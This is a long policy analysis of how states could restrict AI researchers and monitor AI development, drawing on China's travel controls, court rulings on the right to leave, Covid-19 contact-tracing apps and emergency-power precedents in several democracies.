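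The Communist Party also operates inside private companies. Its rules require a party branch wherever at least three members work, and company law obliges firms to support the branch's activities. This gives officials a way to pass on instructions without publishing them. Few private companies would refuse these instructions, because they depend on the government for licences, contracts and permission to list their shares.

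Chinese courts offer little protection. The party supervises judges, and citizens can't sue over government acts in areas such as defence and foreign affairs. The Next Web calls the passport requirement an informal exit ban without judicial review. The government doesn't acknowledge the requirement, so people can hardly appeal against it. In 1998 China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to leave any country, but has never ratified it.

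### Effects on researchers

There is little evidence on the controls' effects because the controls are recent and secret. The Next Web, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Most of that period came before the first known warnings, and the figure isn't limited to Chinese researchers, so it is weak evidence of what China's travel controls have done.

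The controls could make some people leave sooner. ThePrint's report suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

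Researchers thinking of returning to China must also consider whether they could leave again. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen describes what has attracted researchers to China so far. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a lavishly funded institute in Beijing. The chemist Charles Lieber, whom American prosecutors convicted under the China Initiative, is rebuilding his research in Shenzhen. For people like them, generous funding may continue to outweigh the travel controls, especially if they feel unwelcome in America.

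### The right to leave the United States

American citizens normally need a passport to leave the country, so the government could keep researchers at home by refusing to issue one. In the 1950s it refused passports to suspected communists. The artist Rockwell Kent wanted to visit England and attend a peace conference in Helsinki, but the State Department demanded a sworn statement about whether he had ever been a communist. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for him five to four. It held that the right to travel is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse passports over people's beliefs or associations.

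Congress had by then passed a law making it a crime to apply for or use a passport while belonging to a communist organisation that had been ordered to register with the government. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Court struck the law down, six to three, because it applied regardless of why members were travelling, where they were going or how active they were in the organisation. A member could not even visit a relative in Ireland. A law that barred everyone who worked on advanced AI from travelling abroad would have the same fault.

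The government has more power over an individual who is causing harm. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, announced a campaign in 1974 to expose the agency's officers and sources abroad. The State Department revoked his passport in 1979 while he was living in West Germany. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the decision by seven votes to two, saying that national security can outweigh the freedom to travel abroad. The government only had to give its reasons and offer a prompt hearing after the revocation. Officials could probably also revoke a researcher's passport if they had evidence that the researcher planned to give a dangerous algorithm to a hostile state.

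Democracies can also restrict travel to particular countries. The US Supreme Court upheld a ban on using passports for travel to Cuba in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), and since 2017 American passports have not been valid for travel to North Korea without special permission. These examples would give some legal support to a US ban on travel to China, but such a ban would also stop tourists, business people and families.

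American rules more often restrict the work people do abroad. In October 2022, the Commerce Department required Americans to get a licence before helping to develop or make certain advanced chips in China. Several companies withdrew American staff from Chinese factories within days. Engineers may still travel to China, but the rule could end their careers there. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the export law exempts licensing decisions from the usual rules on court review.

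Workers with security clearances must report foreign travel and contacts, and some agencies require approval before private trips. Some workers must also submit their writing for review. These duties are closer to China's controls than any rules for the general public are, but workers learn of them before accepting the clearance.

### The right to leave a European country

The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to leave a country in its Fourth Protocol, which Britain and a few other members have not ratified. Any restriction on that right must be proportionate.

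The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to people who knew state secrets in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Bartik had worked for a state company that developed rockets and spacecraft, and had agreed in writing to protect its secrets. After he resigned in 1996, Russia refused him a passport for private travel for about five years. The court found a violation because Russia had not explained how an automatic ban protected national security, given that Bartik could have passed on what he knew without leaving the country or meeting anyone.

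*Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011) concerned a retired officer who had served at the Baikonur space launch site. Russia argued that the armed forces needed stricter rules, but the court again found the travel ban disproportionate. Russia had promised to lift such restrictions when it joined the Council of Europe in 1996.

These rulings would make it very difficult to ban travel by AI researchers as a group. Bartik knew state secrets, while many AI researchers know only their employer's methods. EU law further limits member states, which may stop a citizen from moving to another member state on security grounds only if that person's own conduct poses a genuine, present and serious threat. The French government could not, for example, keep engineers at home because their employer worried that they would join a German rival.

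### Taiwan's approval rule

Taiwan has the closest democratic equivalent to China's travel approvals. It changed its law on relations with China in 2022, after years of Chinese companies recruiting its chip engineers. Under the law, people who work on "national core key technologies" with government funding above a set level need approval for any trip to mainland China, and the requirement lasts for three years after they stop that work. A committee of officials from the interior ministry, the intelligence service and other bodies decides whether to approve each trip.

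Anyone who goes without permission faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly US$65,000 to $320,000). A person can challenge the decision within the government and then in an administrative court. The government publishes the list of technologies. The first version, from December 2023, had 22 entries. They included methods of making advanced chips, but not AI training in general.

Taiwan's approval requirement for travel to China covers a fairly small group because it depends on how work is funded. A Taiwanese engineer who works on a listed technology entirely with private money can visit China without this approval, whereas China's reported list includes people at private firms because of what they know. The Taiwanese rule also leaves a gap, since an engineer can meet a Chinese recruiter in Tokyo or on a video call from home.

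### South Korea's core technologies

South Korea tries to keep technology in the country without requiring its experts to ask permission to travel. Under a law passed in 2006, the government lists national core technologies whose leak abroad could seriously harm security or the economy. The list has more than 70 entries, including memory chips, displays and batteries. A company needs approval to export a listed technology developed with state funding and must report exports of other listed technologies in advance.

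In South Korea, leaking a core technology abroad is punishable by at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million), a maximum the government raised in 2025. Prosecutors must prove the offence in an ordinary criminal court, and the defendant can appeal. The justice ministry can stop a suspect from leaving the country during an investigation, normally for a month at a time, and the suspect can object to the ministry or sue.

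A separate 2022 law applies to people who haven't broken any rule. It lets companies with strategic technologies designate key specialists and sign contracts with them that limit their freedom to join foreign competitors. If a company fears a leak, it can ask the government for a specialist's travel records. These controls are milder than a travel ban, but an engineer with few other employers to choose from may not feel free to refuse the contract.

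Korean courts also enforce ordinary agreements not to join a rival. In early 2024, a Seoul court ordered a former SK hynix memory-chip designer to stop working for the American company Micron or pay 10 million won a day. The designer's agreement had less than five months left.

### Keeping people or knowledge in

The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who is covered | What the state controls | Penalty | Appeal |
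|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's reported approvals | People officials consider important, and some relatives | Any foreign trip | Not published | None known |
| China's Order 841 | Citizens who break technology-export rules and may endanger security | Leaving the country | Exit ban with no set limit | Required in principle, with a security exception |
| Taiwan | State-funded staff in listed technologies, and for three years afterwards | Trips to mainland China | Fine up to NT$10 million | Government review, then court |
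| South Korea | Holders of listed technologies and their staff | Technology exports | At least three years in prison for leaks abroad | Criminal courts |
| United States, chip rule | All American citizens and residents | Work on advanced chips in China | Up to 20 years in prison | Very limited |

China's travel approvals restrict freedom the most, because they stop harmless trips as well as harmful ones. China also punishes relatives who may know nothing about AI. South Korea's law leaves people free to travel and punishes leaks after a trial, but by then the foreign company may already have the technology. Taiwan restricts some freedom so that it can act earlier, but limits the restrictions to one destination and a published list.

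Yen argues that other democracies should compete for researchers with funding and an open culture instead of copying China. Where the public has paid for someone's training, Yen would consider requiring repayment if they leave, a waiting period before a new job, or reports on later employment. Repayment seems the least intrusive, since the person can still go. A waiting period could harm an AI researcher much more, because a method may be out of date by the time the wait ends.

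Travel controls are best at protecting knowledge that is hard to write down. Chipmaking depends on thousands of small adjustments that engineers learn on the job, so a foreign rival gains much more by hiring an experienced engineer than by reading a paper. Some AI work is similar. If a brain-like algorithm took three years of tuning to run well, preventing the people who tuned it from leaving the country would slow foreign competitors.

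Travel controls alone can't keep an algorithm that fits in a few pages inside a country, because someone who knows a secret can reveal it without travelling, as the judges pointed out in *Bartik*. DeepSeek published R1's training method, so keeping its researchers in China would not have kept the method there. To contain a short algorithm, a government would need to control papers and private messages as well as passports.

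Travel controls would also do almost nothing to enforce a halt on dangerous AI, because a researcher who can't leave the country can still train a model there.

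## Covid-19 contact tracing as a test of emergency surveillance

A government would have to watch a large population closely to find people who train forbidden AI at home, and democracies have rarely done that. The best recent evidence of how such surveillance might turn out comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when many governments recorded whom people met or where they went. The results ranged from an app that probably prevented hundreds of thousands of infections to one that cost more than A$21 million and found two extra cases.

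### Three ways to trace contacts

When someone tests positive for an infectious disease, contact tracers look for the people that person may have infected and ask them to stay at home. Interviews work poorly for finding strangers, such as passengers on the same bus. Tracing apps were designed to detect these contacts using Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones. Each phone broadcasts a random-looking code, which changes regularly, and stores the codes it receives from nearby phones.

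In a decentralised system, a user who tests positive uploads only the codes her own phone has broadcast. Other phones download these codes and check for matches, so the health service never learns who met whom. In a centralised system, she uploads the codes her phone has received, and a government server uses them to identify whom to warn. Australia's COVIDSafe app was partly centralised. Its users registered a name or pseudonym, an age range, a postcode and a phone number, according to *COVID-19 Contact Tracing*. The app looked for people who had spent at least 15 minutes within 1.5 metres of each other.

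Apple and Google strongly influenced the choice between centralised and decentralised apps, because the Bluetooth tracing system they added to their phones in 2020 supported only decentralised ones. Other apps ran badly on iPhones. *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps* describes how Singapore's TraceTogether, the first national tracing app, had to stay open on the screen and drained the battery. Britain tried a centralised app on the Isle of Wight, then switched to the Apple and Google system in June 2020. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the app's director says that the decentralised design gives users more control over their information.

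The third method needs no app, because officials collect phone locations, card payments and camera footage that companies already hold. Phone-network data is often too imprecise to show who stood near whom, which was one reason Australia chose Bluetooth, according to *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*.

| Method | What officials learn | Examples |
|---|---|---|
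| Decentralised app | Very little about any one person | England and Wales; Norway's second app |
| Centralised app | Contacts of users who test positive and upload their records | Australia, Singapore |
| Centralised app with GPS | Movements and contacts of all users | Norway's first app |
| Existing records | Movements, purchases and contacts, whether or not the person agrees | South Korea, Israel |

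### Two voluntary apps

The National Health Service (NHS) launched its contact-tracing app in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) counted 16.5 million regular users by the end of 2020, which was 28% of the population, or about half the people with a suitable phone. The true number may have been lower, because the count was about 13.5 million after a software update in December corrected errors in it.

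Wymant and colleagues estimated the app's effect in two ways. The first was a model that multiplied the number of warnings by the chance that a warned person was infected and by the share of infections that quarantine would prevent. It gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted in just over three months. The second compared neighbouring areas that had similar numbers of cases before the launch, and gave an estimate of 594,000. About 1.9 million cases occurred in that period.

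The second estimate could be too high, because cautious people were probably more likely both to install the app and to avoid infection. But an update on 29 October 2020 created an accidental experiment. It made the app more sensitive, so each case triggered 2.9 times as many warnings. The estimated benefit rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, which is hard to explain if the app had no effect. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Daphne Tsallis, an author of both papers, worked for an engineering company that helped build the app.

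Only about 6% of the people the app warned in 2020 later reported a positive test, compared with 6.9% of those warned by human tracers. People tolerated the false alarms partly because the app's warnings were anonymous and not legally binding, so anyone who ignored one faced no penalty.

Australia's app attracted a similar share of the population but achieved almost nothing. It had 7.9 million registrations, but fewer than 800 users who tested positive agreed to upload their records, according to Health Dispatch's *Scrapped COVIDSafe app only identified two positive cases*. Those uploads produced 2,829 potential close contacts, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023), but human tracers had already found most of them.

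The best evaluation of Australia's contact-tracing app covers New South Wales from May to November 2020. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* summarises its findings: the app detected 15% of close contacts, and 61% of the people it flagged were not close contacts. It found 17 people whom human tracers had missed, but it also made extra work for the tracers. When health minister Mark Butler shut the app down in August 2022, he said it had found two extra cases nationally, so each cost more than A$10 million. The app had little to find in 2020 because Australia had few infections, but its poor accuracy would have been a problem anywhere.

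### Norway's data regulator intervenes

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, used both Bluetooth and GPS and sent the data to a central database. By early June 2020 it had almost 600,000 active users, about a ninth of the population, according to Healthcare IT News' *Norway contact tracing app temporarily banned*.

On 12 June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority gave notice that it would temporarily ban the Smittestopp app from processing personal data. Infections had fallen, so the regulator thought the app's benefits no longer justified its intrusion. It called the app "a very invasive measure, even in an exceptional situation" (Bloomberg Law's *Norway Halts Coronavirus Tracking App Over Privacy Concerns* (2020)). The public health institute stopped collecting data within days and deleted what it had. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, objected that this would leave Norway less prepared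 and with less control over transmission (the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp*).

The proportionality test worked quickly in this case. A regulator with real powers weighed the measure against the danger that month, and officials complied before any court was involved. According to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*, Norway launched a replacement app on 21 December 2020, this time using the Apple and Google system. Stoltenberg's objection had some merit, because the country spent six months without an app, including during the autumn wave.

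### South Korea and the Itaewon nightclubs

South Korean tracers had learned from the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, that patients forget things and sometimes lie. They therefore checked interviews against phone locations, card payments, camera footage and medical records, as *Perceived usefulness of COVID-19 tools for contact tracing among contact tracers* explains. According to the government, a computer system introduced in March 2020 cut the time to reconstruct a patient's movements from about a day to about ten minutes.

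The system's hardest test came in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. Clubs reopened on 30 April 2020, just before a long holiday, and visitors carried the virus across the country. *Coronavirus Disease Exposure and Spread from Nightclubs, South Korea* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) linked at least 246 cases to the clubs. Many visitors had left false details at the door, so Seoul obtained a list from phone companies of about 10,900 people who had been nearby, most of whom had probably never entered a club.

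Some of the clubs served gay customers, and newspapers reported this along with one early patient's age, neighbourhood and type of job. Many gay people in the country hide their sexuality from their families and employers, and a positive test could now reveal it. City officials then offered anonymous tests that required only a phone number, and many more people came forward to be tested.

One infected clubgoer, a private tutor in Incheon, told tracers that he was unemployed. They discovered the lie from his phone's location data a few days later, but by then some of his pupils had caught the virus. A court sent him to prison for six months. The surveillance worked as intended, but fear of exposure had given him a reason to lie.

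A man whom the phone companies had identified as being near the clubs challenged the law in South Korea's Constitutional Court, which upheld it in April 2024. The system has also remained in use beyond the emergency. In June 2022 the government extended it to mpox and other infectious diseases, according to *Detecting mpox infection in the early epidemic*, and investigators used it alongside interviews about patients' sexual contacts.

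### Israel's security service

Israel went further by using a system built for other purposes. Emergency regulations of 17 March 2020 let the Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, search its phone-location data for people who had crossed paths with patients. *Fear of panoptic surveillance* notes that these people had to quarantine, whereas a similar app the health ministry launched six days later was voluntary.

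After a month, the authorities credited the tracking with finding 36.8% of known cases and put its false-positive rate at 5%. But in October 2020 Israel's State Comptroller reported that only about 3.5% of the people the agency identified were infected, compared with 24% of those identified by human tracers. Location data can't show whether a wall separated two people. Unlike users of the NHS app, Israelis whom the system wrongly flagged had to stay at home or face a fine, unless officials accepted an appeal.

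The Supreme Court restricted the programme twice. In April 2020 it ruled that the government could not continue without a law from parliament, and that tracking an infected journalist required the journalist's consent or a court order. Parliament passed a law in July. On 1 March 2021, after the agency had been tracking patients for most of a year, the court ordered the government to track only patients who would not cooperate with human tracers, starting in the middle of that month. The government revived the programme in November 2021 when the Omicron variant appeared, and dropped it within days.

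### When the police wanted the data

Singapore's government had promised that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal procedure law. Police had already done so in a murder case. By then about 78% of residents had joined the programme, partly because the government planned to require the app or a matching token for entry to shops and workplaces.

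After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February that let police use the data only to investigate seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The law clarified the rules, but it also confirmed a use that the government had told people at sign-up would not happen.

In Germany a clear prohibition didn't prevent misuse. Luca was a private app that recorded visits to restaurants and bars, and German law allowed health offices to use its data only for tracing infections. In late 2021 police in Mainz were investigating the death of a man who had fallen after leaving a pub. They persuaded the health office to obtain the details of other guests and contacted 21 of them as possible witnesses. Prosecutors later admitted they had no legal basis for using the data and apologised.

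Police could not have obtained the same information from Germany's official tracing app, which was decentralised and kept no such list. For the same reason, deciding not to collect AI researchers' records protects them much more than a promise about how officials will use the records. Australia tried to protect its central records with criminal penalties of up to five years in prison, and with a law that repealed itself 90 days after the minister declared the app unnecessary. That protection held, but the minister did not make the declaration until 15 months after the last new data had arrived.

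### What people said and what they did

Early surveys suggested that many people would install contact-tracing apps. In March and April 2020, Samuel Altmann and colleagues asked 5,995 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States whether they would install one, and about three-quarters said they probably or definitely would. Three weeks after France launched its app in June 2020, people had downloaded it fewer than 2 million times in a country of 67 million, and it had warned 14 people.

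Saying yes to a hypothetical app takes no effort, and respondents could imagine one that worked well. They also answered during the first wave, when the threat was most frightening. People who refused mainly cited distrust of the government and worries about privacy.

Support also declined once people had an app. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* (Exley, Boadu and colleagues, 2026) reports eight surveys of smartphone users in England and Wales between October 2020 and December 2021, starting with 2,023 people. The share of respondents in supportive groups fell from 56% to 29%. Installation stayed near 50%, so many people kept the app after their support had faded. Those who trusted the government to control the virus were more supportive, and those less worried about the risk to the country were more likely to oppose the app.

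The decline may have happened because people had grown tired of the measures and lost confidence in the government. The size of the threat at the time can't fully explain it, because infections were rising again in the last survey. In summer 2021 the app sent so many warnings that newspapers called it a "pingdemic", and the number of users fell.

In two large British surveys from spring 2020, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues found that more people accepted tracking if it would stop after a fixed time or if they could opt out. But whether people used contact-tracing apps depended heavily on convenience and pressure. The number of active NHS app users rose to 18 million by early July 2021, apparently because venues had to record their visitors and the app made this easy. Singapore's high uptake had a similar cause.

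### What the official inquiries found

Official inquiries have mostly criticised how governments organised contact tracing. An Australian Senate committee said the COVIDSafe app had "offered limited public value" and urged the government to stop spending money on it, according to upstart, a student news site. A wider Australian inquiry warned in October 2024 that trust had eroded and that people were unlikely to accept many of the same measures again.

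Britain's official inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) on 19 November. It found that the country had been unprepared and its tracing system was costly, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. People who had to isolate received too little financial and practical help, and those with little access to technology found the apps hard to use. The inquiry made nine recommendations, including local support plans and better data collection.

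The finding about support matters for any surveillance that relies on cooperation. A cleaner who would lose a week's pay by isolating had a good reason to switch off Bluetooth or avoid a test. Researchers would have an even stronger reason not to cooperate if reporting a doubtful experiment would end their careers.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The pandemic is a favourable case for surveillance, because people could see the danger. Governments published death counts every day, and many people knew someone who had been ill. Norway's regulator used the same figures to judge when the app had become disproportionate. Nobody could publish a daily count of secret AI projects, so officials and critics would both struggle to show whether monitoring was still needed.

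AI monitoring might also have to last much longer than Covid tracking. Support for the NHS app almost halved in 15 months, while Scher and colleagues envision a halt on advanced AI that could last decades. An end date made Covid tracking more acceptable, but an AI monitoring law with a short end date would need repeated renewal, perhaps without any new evidence of danger.

People also gained something from contact tracing, since a warning could protect a user's parents and a successful system might let restaurants reopen sooner. By contrast, an engineer who lets the government monitor her experiments gains only a small share in everyone's safety, and she may lose time, privacy and commercial secrets.

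The apps could also succeed while missing most infections. A warning required both people to have the app, so if 28% of the population used it and people mixed at random, it would cover about 8% of encounters (0.28 × 0.28). That was still enough to slow the epidemic, because each prevented infection also prevented others. AI monitoring, by contrast, might catch nine out of ten secret projects and still fail completely if the tenth succeeded.

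Resistance may be the hardest problem. The most private design worked because infected people reported themselves, yet Kendall and colleagues estimate that about half of NHS app users who tested positive did not agree to warn their contacts. People hiding an AI project would not report it. A government looking for them would need something closer to the South Korean or Israeli method, which draws on records people can't easily withhold. But someone with the skill to build advanced AI could work on a computer that never connects to the internet.

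In other respects, monitoring AI development could be easier to accept. The top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, fewer than one for every 3,000 users of the NHS app. Inspectors could examine training runs on company machines without tracking where staff go or whom they meet. Employers could pay for the time monitoring takes, and governments could write the rules before an emergency instead of during one. A false alarm might lead to a conversation with an auditor rather than two weeks of isolation at home. These advantages would disappear if people could train dangerous systems on home computers.

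The anonymous tests in Itaewon also suggest a milder way to deal with people who hide. A laboratory could let staff report a forbidden experiment without giving their names, and a government could promise not to prosecute people who reported their own experiments early. These measures would work best for people who had broken a rule by accident or regretted it.

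## Which democracies could sustain such controls

Controls on advanced AI might have to last much longer than the pandemic measures did. Whether a democracy could keep them that long depends on how many people they affect, how visible the danger is, and the country's courts, emergency powers, watchdogs and politics.

### What ends a control early

Courts that can strike down laws can end a control. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police looked for hidden terrorists by collecting records from universities and other institutions, then filtering them by age, religion and country of birth. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, they received data on about 5 million people. As far as the Federal Constitutional Court could tell, the searches uncovered nobody. The court ruled in 2006 that police needed evidence of a concrete danger, not just the general fear of attacks since 2001. If German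 authorities searched AI users' records for someone secretly training a model, they would face the same objection.

A leader who tries to bypass these limits by declaring an emergency may lose office. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and put the media under military control. Parliament voted to end it within three hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April.

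An end date makes politicians reconsider a measure, but they may simply renew it. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948, and its parliament has extended it ever since.

### Suspending rights in an emergency

European governments can formally suspend some human rights for a time, which lawyers call derogation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) sets out three conditions:

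- There is a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation".
- The measures go no further than the situation strictly requires.
- They don't conflict with the country's other duties under international law.

The government must also tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why, so that the suspension becomes public.

The European Court of Human Rights usually trusts governments to judge whether an emergency exists. The danger must be actual or imminent, but a government can act before disaster strikes. The court has never required an emergency to be short, and it accepted that terrorism in Northern Ireland remained an emergency for many years. But in 2021 it held that Armenia had not shown that protests after an election threatened the life of the nation. It would probably also reject a claim of emergency based on a forecast that AI will become dangerous in several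 decades.

Judges examine the measures more closely. They ask whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether the government kept reviewing whether the measures were needed, what safeguards people had and whether anyone suffered discrimination. They also become stricter as the emergency fades. This would be awkward for a long halt on AI, because the better the controls worked, the harder it would be for the government to prove it still needed them.

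Governments may not suspend certain rights even in an emergency, including protection from torture, slavery and retrospective punishment. A government therefore could not imprison a researcher for publishing an algorithm if doing so was not a crime at the time. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has no derogation clause, so where EU law applies, a member state would still have to satisfy the EU's Court of Justice.

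Exceptional powers can become normal even when a government takes them under an Article 15 derogation. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and derogated from the Convention. Officials then suspected some people of planning violence at a climate summit and used the emergency law to confine them to their homes, a case listed in the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* (2026). The emergency lasted almost two years, and when it ended, parliament put versions of several of its powers into ordinary law. Greene (2020) argued at the start of the pandemic that governments should use Article 15 for lockdowns, because stretching ordinary law to cover them could also make exceptional powers normal.

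### The Belmarsh ruling and the limits of British courts

After the September 11 attacks, Britain derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the home secretary could hold them indefinitely if Britain could not deport them, for example because they might face torture at home. Many were in Belmarsh prison in London.

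Nine detainees took their case to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, where nine judges heard it instead of the usual five. Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention* calls it one of the most important constitutional cases in recent years. On 16 December 2004 the judges ruled for the detainees by eight to one.

Only Lord Hoffmann denied that there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation. The rest of the majority objected to the government's response. The law detained foreign suspects but left British suspects free, though they could be just as dangerous. A foreign suspect could also leave prison if another country would take him, and might then continue plotting there. The judges concluded that the detention was disproportionate and discriminated by nationality. A law that confined only foreign AI researchers would have the same weakness.

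The judges quashed the home secretary's derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention, according to LCCSA's *A (FC) & Ors v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). The ruling itself freed nobody, because under the Human Rights Act 1998 such a declaration leaves an Act of Parliament in force. British courts can overturn ministers' decisions and most regulations that breach Convention rights, and they must interpret Acts in line with those rights where they can. If an Act's wording makes that impossible, only Parliament or a minister using powers from Parliament can change it, and both may refuse.

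Parliament responded to the Belmarsh ruling in March 2005 by replacing the detention power, as the case note *A. v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005) describes. The new law created control orders, which applied to British suspects too. An order could impose a curfew and restrict a person's internet use and whom they met, all without a criminal trial. Parliament renewed the power every year until it introduced a milder version in 2011. Only 52 people ever received an order, which probably helps explain why the system lasted.

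Parliament can also override judges more directly. In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Rwanda was not safe for asylum seekers sent there. The next year Parliament passed an Act requiring courts to treat it as safe, and the plan ended only because the government lost an election. A British government with a large majority could therefore keep a control on AI research that American or German judges would strike down, although researchers could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

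### Fourteen years of American phone records

Secrecy can help a control last. In late 2001 the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not the content of the calls. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) explains how the programme worked. Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government watchdog.

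Before searching the database for a phone number, the NSA needed one of 22 officials to find reasonable grounds to suspect that the number was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then see the number's contacts, those contacts' contacts, and one further round of contacts. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would cover about a million people (100 × 100 × 100). A government that suspected one AI researcher could search the same way and quickly cover most people in the field.

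At first the president reauthorised the NSA's programme every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the secret surveillance court began approving it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The court renewed its approval about every 90 days, so the programme always had an end date. Yet the court approved it for more than seven years before any judge wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it. That opinion came in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's leak revealed the programme. Before the leak, the people whose records the NSA held didn't know about the programme, so they could not challenge the government's reading of the law.

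The oversight board had existed in its current form since 2007, but it had no full-time chairman until Medine took office, days before the first newspaper story. In January 2014 it concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis, for four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Records of potentially every call in the country could not all be "relevant" to an investigation in any normal sense.
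- Phone companies had to supply new records every day, while the law covered records they already held.
- The law allowed the FBI to collect records, but not the NSA.

Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of this analysis. The board saw no evidence that officials had acted in bad faith. But it found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States, according to Courthouse News, and it recommended ending the collection.

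In May 2015 a federal appeals court also ruled that the programme went beyond what Section 215 allowed, as EPIC's *Watchdog Report Shows Wiretap Powers Ineffective* (2016) notes. Congress banned bulk collection under the section the following month, and the NSA stopped it in November. The programme had run for 14 years, but it lasted only about two and a half years after the public learned of it.

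The board could only advise, so ending the programme also required a leak, a court ruling and an Act of Congress. Its independence has since proved fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of its members, leaving it without a quorum. A board without a quorum could do little to supervise a secret programme for monitoring AI researchers.

### Japan's clearances and secret patents

Japan has introduced two narrower controls and publishes figures on both. Its clearance law took effect on 16 May 2025 and covers sensitive government information about infrastructure and supply chains. An older law already covered information on defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. Kyodo's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes* reports that critics warned the background checks could invade privacy.

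Japan's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (Japanese Law Translation, 2024) allows investigators to ask applicants for a security clearance about crime, drugs, alcohol, mental illness, debts, past misuse of information and links to hostile activity. Investigators also collect the names, birth dates, addresses and nationalities of close relatives, in-laws and anyone who lives with the applicant. A clearance lasts up to ten years.

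The check requires the applicant's consent. If a contractor's employee refuses, the government tells the contractor, which may use that information only to protect secrets. Someone who fails normally receives reasons and can complain in writing, but the complaint goes to the head of the agency that made the decision. The law provides no independent appeal.

By the end of 2025 the Japanese government had cleared 18 officials, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026). No company employee had gone through the process. According to the Cabinet Office's first report on the law, nobody failed, three people refused consent and two withdrew it. The total is low partly because a transition period let agencies choose officials to handle the information without a clearance until May 2026. Agencies had already requested 217 investigations.

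Far more people go through checks under the older secrets law. The government's report on that law lists 64,939 assessments in 2025, only five of which ended in refusal. Either agencies put forward only people they expect to pass, or the checks seldom find anything.

Japan's secret-patent system began in May 2024. Before then, Japan, Argentina and Mexico were the only G20 countries without one, according to an outline published by Japio, a Japanese patent information organisation. The system covers 25 fields, including stealth aircraft, submarine warfare and the reprocessing of nuclear fuel (Pacific Forum, 2025). The government can stop an applicant from publishing or using an invention, but must compensate them for losses.

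Japan's patent office referred 90 applications for a security review in the first 11 months of the country's patent secrecy system, according to the Cabinet Office's *2024年度 特許出願の非公開に関する制度における実施状況*, and 106 in the following year, according to the next annual report. None became secret. The United States issues dozens or even hundreds of new secrecy orders a year.

Both Japanese laws look sustainable because they have restricted so few people, but for the same reason neither has been seriously tested in court. Neither would cover a hobbyist who trained a model at home. The clearance law covers only government information and research that companies agree to do for the government, and the patent system has the same gap as the American one.

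### Seven countries compared

The table gives a judgement on whether each country could keep a control in place for ten years or more, and cites a law or ruling in support. Publication bans are bans on independent scientific papers. Vetting applies to people in sensitive jobs, travel limits to particular people, and broad monitoring to people who are not under suspicion.

| Country | Publication bans | Vetting | Travel limits | Broad monitoring |
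|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unlikely: *New York Times v. United States* (1971) | Likely: *Navy v. Egan* (1988) | Likely: *Haig v. Agee* (1981) | Unlikely: *Carpenter* (2018), *Chatrie* (2026) |
| Britain | Possible: Export Control Act 2002, which Parliament could change | Likely: Immigration Rules on academic approval | Likely: Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 | Possible: Investigatory Powers Act 2016 |
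| Germany | Unlikely: Basic Law, Article 5 | Likely: Security Clearance Check Act (1994) | Likely: *Elfes* (1957) | Unlikely: 2006 ruling on police searches of records |
| Japan | Unlikely: Constitution, Article 21 | Likely: 2024 clearance law | Likely: Passport Act, Article 13 | Unlikely: Constitution, Article 21 |
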